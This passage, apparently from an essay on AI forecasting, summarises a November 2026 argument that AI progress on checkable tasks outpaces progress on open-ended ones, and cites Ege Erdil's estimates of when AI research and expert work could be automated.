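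In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect rapid progress and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. If they are right about the gap, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will match experts in other fields. It could still be a good guide to progress on the checkable parts of AI research, but how far those parts can advance without the rest is unknown.

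Forecasts differ accordingly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, a decade after Patel expects AI to match the best experts. Even so, 20% before 2029 is a high estimate for someone on the slower side of the debate.
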